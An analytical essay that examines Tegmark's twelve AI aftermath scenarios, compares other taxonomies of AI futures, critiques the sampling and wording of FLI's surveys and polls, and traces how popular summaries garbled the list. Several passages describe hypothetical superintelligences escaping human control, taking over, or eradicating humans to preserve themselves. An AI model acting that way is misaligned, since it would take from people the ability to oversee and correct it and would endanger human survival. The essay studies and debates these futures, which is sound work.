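Causing extinction would probably take something worse than today's weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard argued in 1950 that hydrogen bombs surrounded by cobalt could kill everyone on Earth. Radioactive cobalt has a half-life of about five years, which is long enough for it to settle everywhere but short enough to give a lethal dose. A government might build such a device as the perfect deterrent, or combine it with an engineered virus that spreads widely before anyone notices it. Tegmark also imagines two superpowers with billions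 of tiny attack drones. Each side's drones spare only people who wear that side's electronic tag, so a war kills everyone because nobody wears both tags. The drones use AI that is far short of superintelligence.

### Do the twelve scenarios cover the possibilities?

Tegmark gives two tables, one summarising the scenarios and one listing their properties. Comparing properties is a good way to find gaps and overlaps. The answers here are one reading of his descriptions.

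| Scenario | Is there a superintelligence? | Do humans exist? | Are they in control? | Are they safe? | Are they happy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | Only of their own property | No | Some are |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not from one another | It varies |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | They feel that they are | Mostly | Mostly |
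| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Some are | It depends on the controllers | It depends on the controllers |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Yes | No | While the AI stays interested | No |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Descendants | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it lasts | Mostly |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A bureaucracy is | Not from the state | Most don't know what they are missing |
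| Reversion | Not any more | Yes | Yes | Not from nature | Unclear |
| Self-destruction | No | No | – | – | – |

The list is complete in a broad sense, because it covers all four combinations of superintelligence existing or not and humans existing or not. But these two questions don't distinguish the conquerors scenario from the descendants scenario, since both have a superintelligence and no humans. Asking whether anyone is conscious doesn't distinguish them either, because nobody knows whether the AIs would be conscious.

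Several scenarios could also occur in the same history. A gatekeeper could watch over an egalitarian utopia, and an enslaved god could escape and become a conqueror. Over 10,000 years, humanity might pass through four or five of the twelve scenarios.

The biggest gap in Tegmark's list is among the futures where humans survive without a superintelligence. In his three, people abolish property, spy on everyone or forget modern technology. He leaves out a future in which AI cures diseases and does much of the world's work, politics carries on more or less as usual, and superintelligence never arrives. The forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* calls this future "No ASI" (no artificial superintelligence). People might decide against building one or be unable to. Another post, *60+ Possible Futures*, suggests that even AGI could be too hard for human minds to work out, take too much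 energy and material, or be impossible in principle. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, also allows for the possibility that machine intelligence never reaches the human level.

Tegmark knew that some experts expected AGI to take centuries or never arrive. He set their view aside because chapter 4 assumes that people will build it. His long time span also partly justifies leaving this future out. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for 10,000 years of failure to build AGI than for 50, so AI that is merely useful might be a stage on the way to something else. But a physical or economic limit could make it permanent, and people planning for the next few decades need to consider this future even if it is temporary.

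### What does a tree of questions add?

Three of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds fall in this gap in Tegmark's list. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints people, much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI changes life as much as the industrial revolution did but remains a tool, and it does far more good than harm. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but with mass unemployment, heavy surveillance and a tiny rich elite. The other two worlds are Singularia, a utopia under godlike AIs, and Paperclipalypse, in which AIs cause human extinction. AI-Fizzle looks much less likely now than it did in 2023. The contrast between Futurama and AI-Dystopia remains more relevant, because it depends on who benefits from AI rather than on how intelligent it becomes.

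In the comments, the physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged inside Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considered cyborg life heaven, hell or neither. With any list of named worlds, someone can always think of another that may not clearly fit.

*Possible Futures* (Fernando Borretti, 2026) arranges ten outcomes in a tree of six questions, which makes each outcome easier to locate. The questions include whether people reach superintelligence and whether they align it (give it the values they intend).

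| Path through the questions | Borretti's outcome | Closest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people cause extinction before anyone reaches superintelligence | Misuse Doom | Self-destruction |
| People ban superintelligence | Butlerian Jihad | 1984, though a treaty might be enough |
| No superintelligence; people still have jobs | Enduring Complementarity | None |
| No superintelligence; AI does almost all jobs | Permanent Underclass | None |
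| Superintelligence follows a system of values | The Singleton | Benevolent dictator or gatekeeper |
| One superintelligence obeys its operator | The World State | Enslaved god |
| A few superintelligences obey their operators | Power Concentration | None |
| Many superintelligences obey their operators | MAD World | None |
| Unaligned superintelligence is fatal | Classic Doom | Conquerors |
| Unaligned superintelligence mostly leaves humans alone | Orion's Arm | Libertarian utopia, loosely |

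Borretti asks whether people reach superintelligence, so he has to say what happens if they don't, and this gives him two futures that Tegmark lacks. He also has to say how many superintelligences there are. Tegmark considers rival enslaved gods only briefly and dismisses them as unstable.

A tree can also include probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts with the probability p₁ that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy, arrives within a set period. With probability 1 − p₁ it doesn't, and the result is "more of the same", with no existential risk from AI and no great acceleration in growth. If it does arrive, the later questions include whether AI takes over and whether its goals suit humanity's long-run flourishing. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of arrival is 80%, the chance of a takeover if it arrives is 50%, and the chance that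 the AI's goals are bad for humans if it takes over is 25%. The chance of a bad takeover is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. Someone who expects progress to stall can lower the first number and keep the others.

History may not follow the branches of Borretti's tree in order. He notes that a ban on superintelligence might fail and put everyone back at the start. The tree also branches on whether AI will do almost all jobs, but not on who will own it. In his Permanent Underclass, people live on welfare or on whatever capital they had when their jobs disappeared, and those without capital can no longer work their way up. The egalitarian utopia could use much the same robots, but everyone there has a claim to what the robots make.

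## What did the public survey find, and how has the list been used and misreported?

Readers of *Life 3.0* could answer Tegmark's question through an online survey on FLI's website. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people. The page is dated 15 August 2017, eight days before the book went on sale in the United States, but FLI must have revised it later, because it links to the summary that Conn published on 28 August. Tegmark promised regular updates, but the page still gave a total of 14,866 in November 2026.

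### What did people say they wanted?

The survey covered most of the questions that open chapter 5 and added one about timing:

- When might AI surpass people at every intellectual task, if it ever does, and would that be good?
- Should superintelligence exist?
- What kind of future would you like?
- Who should control a superintelligence, if people build one?
- Should an AI helper of your own be conscious?
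- What should a future civilisation aim for?
- Should life spread into the cosmos?
- Which of the twelve scenarios do you prefer?

FLI showed the results as charts. The text around them gives no percentages and doesn't name a favourite among the twelve scenarios.

Tegmark didn't name one either when he talked about the results the following year. In his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark (2018) mentioned a recent "opinion poll", presumably this one, since the topics match. According to Amara's transcript of the talk, he was struck that most people wanted superintelligence. They agreed most that life should spread into the cosmos, and much less about who or what should be in charge. He was amused that some wanted only machines in charge, and he reported "total disagreement" about the role of humans.

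The majority in favour of superintelligence probably included people who wanted incompatible things. One person might have said yes while imagining a captive machine that takes human orders, and another while imagining machines that rule without humans. Each might well prefer no superintelligence to the other's version. A yes or no doesn't reveal this disagreement, which is a good reason to ask about whole scenarios as well.

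### Who answered?

Anyone could take FLI's survey, but most people never heard of it. Because the 14,866 respondents selected themselves, the usual margin of error doesn't apply. For a random sample of that size, it would have been about 0.8 percentage points.

A made-up example shows how far off the results could be. Suppose 40% of the public want superintelligence, and they are three times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. Their share of the responses would be (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. A minority would look like a two-thirds majority, and collecting more responses in the same way wouldn't correct the error. The bias could also favor the opposite view, since a book about the dangers of AI attracts worried readers too. Nobody can work out the size of the error without knowing who chose to respond.

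People often found the survey through the book. Inside the Next Transition's blog post *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shared the survey after its writer came across FLI in *Life 3.0*. The post linked to the results before the survey, so readers could see earlier responses before answering. A blog at NTU, a university in Singapore, also directed readers to the survey, just after mentioning predictions that superintelligent robots would end human civilisation.

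Frank Rose, who reviewed the book for the Wall Street Journal in August 2017, thought that inviting the public to choose its future was noble but naive. He also complained that the website was "chockablock with promo material for the book". The complaint is fair, since FLI's results page tells visitors that they can learn much more about the scenarios when they order the book. A page that sells a book will tend to reach people who are interested in buying it, though this doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the answers.

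The survey's wording also matters. The question about AI helpers contrasts a conscious one with a "zombie" that can at best pretend, which makes the unconscious helper sound rather sinister. Anyone who hadn't read chapter 5 had to rely on Conn's one-sentence summaries, which can mislead. Her entry for reversion, for example, omits the pandemic, so people who chose it may have thought it meant only a quiet farming life.

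Even a perfectly representative sample could have produced a misleading winner if each person could choose only one scenario. Suppose 30% of people want a kind AI to run the world, but split evenly between the benevolent dictator and the protector god. If 20% choose the egalitarian utopia and no other scenario gets more, it comes first, although more people wanted a kind AI in charge. Asking people to rank the scenarios, or to mark every one they could accept, would have avoided this.

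The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford, reported a more careful survey, in which the polling firm YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of Americans in June 2018. *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't confirm or refute the majority for superintelligence in Tegmark's survey. Still, more than a third took no side even on this milder question. People who seek out a survey about superintelligence probably have firmer opinions than most.

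### What did Americans say in 2025?

The Future of Life Institute later commissioned or ran a more conventional poll, which its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises. The poll covered 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read short explanations of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before answering, so they didn't need to have read a book. The poll is much better evidence of what Americans think than the 2017 survey, though it had fewer than a seventh as many respondents.

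| | 2017 survey | 2025 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered? | 14,866 people who chose to take it | 2,000 US adults in a national survey |
| Main subject | What sort of future people want | How, and whether, to develop advanced AI |
| View of superintelligence | Most wanted it, by Tegmark's apparent account | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| View of regulation | Not among the published questions | 73% for strong regulation, 12% against |

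Only 5% wanted developers to build expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 17% said it should never be built, and another 40% wanted development halted until the AI was proven safe and controllable. About half expected superhuman AI within five years.

Different people answered different questions in 2017 and 2025, so these results don't show that people turned against superintelligence after 2017. The 2017 question was whether people wanted superintelligence, with no mention of when it would arrive or how safe it would be. Someone could say yes to that and still say in 2025 that nobody should build it until it is safe. The 64% includes both such people and those who never want it.

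The poll also asked who should determine the direction of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies close behind, and respondents trusted AI companies and their leaders much less. Tegmark's survey asked who should control a world that already has superintelligence, whereas this newer question is about who should decide whether and how to build it, which is closer to what Impett thought the book neglected.

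The poll supported FLI's own campaign, and its wording combined two ideas. The 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development, which doesn't tell us how many people would accept fast development under strict rules. But polls by other organisations, which FLI cites, support the general finding. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Pew Research found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The broad demand for more regulation looks solid, even if the size of FLI's majority depends on its wording.

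FLI released the poll in October 2025 together with its call for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the campaign, now dated March 2026 on FLI's website, quotes Tegmark: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted the fastest possible development from 100%. But only 64% chose to wait for proof of safety or never build superintelligence. The other 31% chose neither position, but are all included in Tegmark's figure as opponents of a race.

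Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of a talk Tegmark gave in Lisbon in 2025, makes the even stronger claim that 95% of Americans favour AI tools over a superintelligence that could make humanity obsolete. The poll doesn't support this, because the 95% includes anyone who wants superintelligence built at a moderate pace, and such a person may not prefer tools. An AI wrote the summary from an automatic transcript, so the exaggeration may not be his.

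### Did Tegmark change his mind?

In 2017 Tegmark treated control by machines as one option to discuss. He showed his own leanings in his TED talk, where he repeated his main objections to the enslaved god and descendants scenarios. He also called giving up advanced technology "suicide" from a cosmic perspective, because sooner or later an asteroid or supervolcano would kill everyone.

Tegmark preferred what Eliezer Yudkowsky has called friendly AI, which nobody enslaves but which treats people well because it shares their values. He said this "could be awesome". It could build many kinds of society, from the pious to the hedonistic, and let people choose where to live. This closely resembles the benevolent dictator's division of Earth into sectors, though in the talk he left out that scenario's implants, which can kill people, and described the arrangement as making people the masters of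 their own destiny.

The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. So Tegmark hasn't ruled out superintelligence forever. In 2018, he said that AGI had to go right the first time and that people who didn't want human extinction should have a say.

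The demand for control is harder to reconcile with his earlier hopes. Nobody controls a benevolent dictator or a protector god once it is running. Only the enslaved god clearly stays under human control, and Tegmark had listed that scenario's faults in his TED talk. Perhaps "controllably" means only that developers can reliably give an AI the values they intend. If it means that people can always overrule the AI, the statement rules out the kind of future he found most attractive.

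Timing probably explains much of the shift. At FLI's 2017 conference, the median guess was that AGI would arrive in 30 years. Hardin's press release says that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years and that companies are racing to build it without adequate safeguards. Someone who still thinks friendly AI would be wonderful can reasonably want to stop a race that is unlikely to produce it.

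The campaign also promotes a future that the twelve scenarios leave out, with controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education but no superintelligence. Such a society might well be able to deflect an asteroid, so Tegmark's 2018 objection to low technology doesn't apply. The closest scenario on his list is 1984, in which a surveillance state enforces the ban, but nobody in FLI's campaign is proposing such a state.

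### How did MIT get the credit?

On 29 March 2026, the channel Species | Documenting AGI released a video called "MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI". MIT didn't make the video, despite its title. A repost on the website Tax Heal names Species as the one exploring these futures. *Species*, a listing of the channel's output on socialdiscovery.app, describes explainers with a strong emphasis on worst-case scenarios.

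The title alone misled people. On 21 April, *MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI*, a post on the blog Bright Shiny Objects, said that "experts from MIT" discuss the scenarios in the video and sort the outcomes into twelve endings.

Some writers credit Tegmark but change or add details. In *The 12 Futures of AI*, Bucciarelli (2026) correctly credits Tegmark and *Life 3.0*, but begins with self-destruction and explains why "Tegmark starts here", when Tegmark puts it last. Bucciarelli also states that the average AI researcher gives AI a one in six chance of wiping out humanity, although Tegmark attached no probabilities to his scenarios.

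A forum user called intercst, in *MIT Professor*, posted a list of twelve outcomes "as described by Tegmark" after someone complained that 35 minutes was too long and asked for a summary. Its first four entries are in the same order as Bucciarelli's, starting with "We Destroy Ourselves First (No AI Required)", so the two lists probably share a source, perhaps the video. The forum list has no reversion scenario, and its twelfth entry, "The Choice We Make Right Now", isn't an outcome. It also gives "incompetence in handling humanity" as a way a conquering AI might cause extinction. Tegmark had argued nearly the opposite at TED, that the real threat was a competent AI whose goals differ from ours.

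The most popular reply in that thread proposed a future missing from the list, in which AI becomes a valuable tool, never gets close to being a god, and has to compete with many other AIs. The writer thought this was the most likely and most important possibility. Borretti and others fill the same gap with their own futures.

The Blaze Media article that credited MIT itself with the list appeared on 20 May. It reports the broadcaster Pat Gray reading out the twelve outcomes. It mentions neither Tegmark nor the Species video, so there is no good reason to assume the list came from the video. It keeps seven of Tegmark's names: libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia, benevolent dictator, gatekeeper, protector god, zookeeper and 1984. It omits enslaved god, conquerors, descendants, reversion and self-destruction.

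Five others take their place. In the "cyborg enhancement path", people integrate AI into their bodies and minds. In the "self-preservation replacement scenario", an AI eradicates humans because they are in its way, which is close to Tegmark's conquerors scenario. In the "apocalyptic future", a badly designed superintelligence breaks free and destroys civilisation. In the "oops scenario", people try to build a controlled AI and fail. These last three are hard to tell apart. In the "boredom scenario", AI does everything so well that people lose their sense of purpose. This makes a separate scenario out of one of Tegmark's complaints about the benevolent dictator.

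The Blaze version also changes some of the scenarios whose names it keeps. Tegmark's zookeeper keeps people who hate their captivity, but in the Blaze version they live comfortably, as if in a nature reserve. The Blaze protector god still guards humanity but, unlike Tegmark's, isn't described as hiding.

### What happened to the futures without superintelligence?

In Conn's summary of the twelve scenarios, superintelligence never arrives in four of them. Wikipedia's article on *Life 3.0*, as of 30 November 2026, included AI in its versions of all four. The Blaze list includes only two of the four, and AI has a leading role in its versions of both.

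| Scenario | Conn | Encyclopedia article | Blaze Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | A fair AI makes sure that everyone shares equally | AI and robots produce so much that ownership becomes obsolete |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans some AI research | A government or corporation watches everyone with superintelligent AI | AI creates an inescapable surveillance state |
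| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological life, which prevents superintelligence | People give up advanced technology after an AI disaster | Missing |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means | A badly designed AI causes a war, a disease or a climate crisis | Missing |

The encyclopedia article also wrongly described wealth in the libertarian utopia as widely distributed, though in Tegmark's version people without property could end up destitute. Its suggestion that the zookeeper might keep humans for their bioelectricity is closer to the film *The Matrix* than to anything in chapter 5.

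These errors are understandable, because Tegmark called the twelve "AI aftermath scenarios" and anyone summarising a list with that name will naturally look for AI in each one. But his chapter first asks whether there should be superintelligence at all, and the altered lists are of little use to a reader who answers no. That reader also misses the warning in the self-destruction scenario that humanity could kill itself off without superintelligence.

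The encyclopedia's change to the 1984 scenario matters most for current politics. Tegmark used the scenario to show what people might have to give up to prevent superintelligence, so it is a warning to those who want a ban, including his own institute. In the encyclopedia's version, a superintelligence does the spying, which makes the scenario an argument for a ban.
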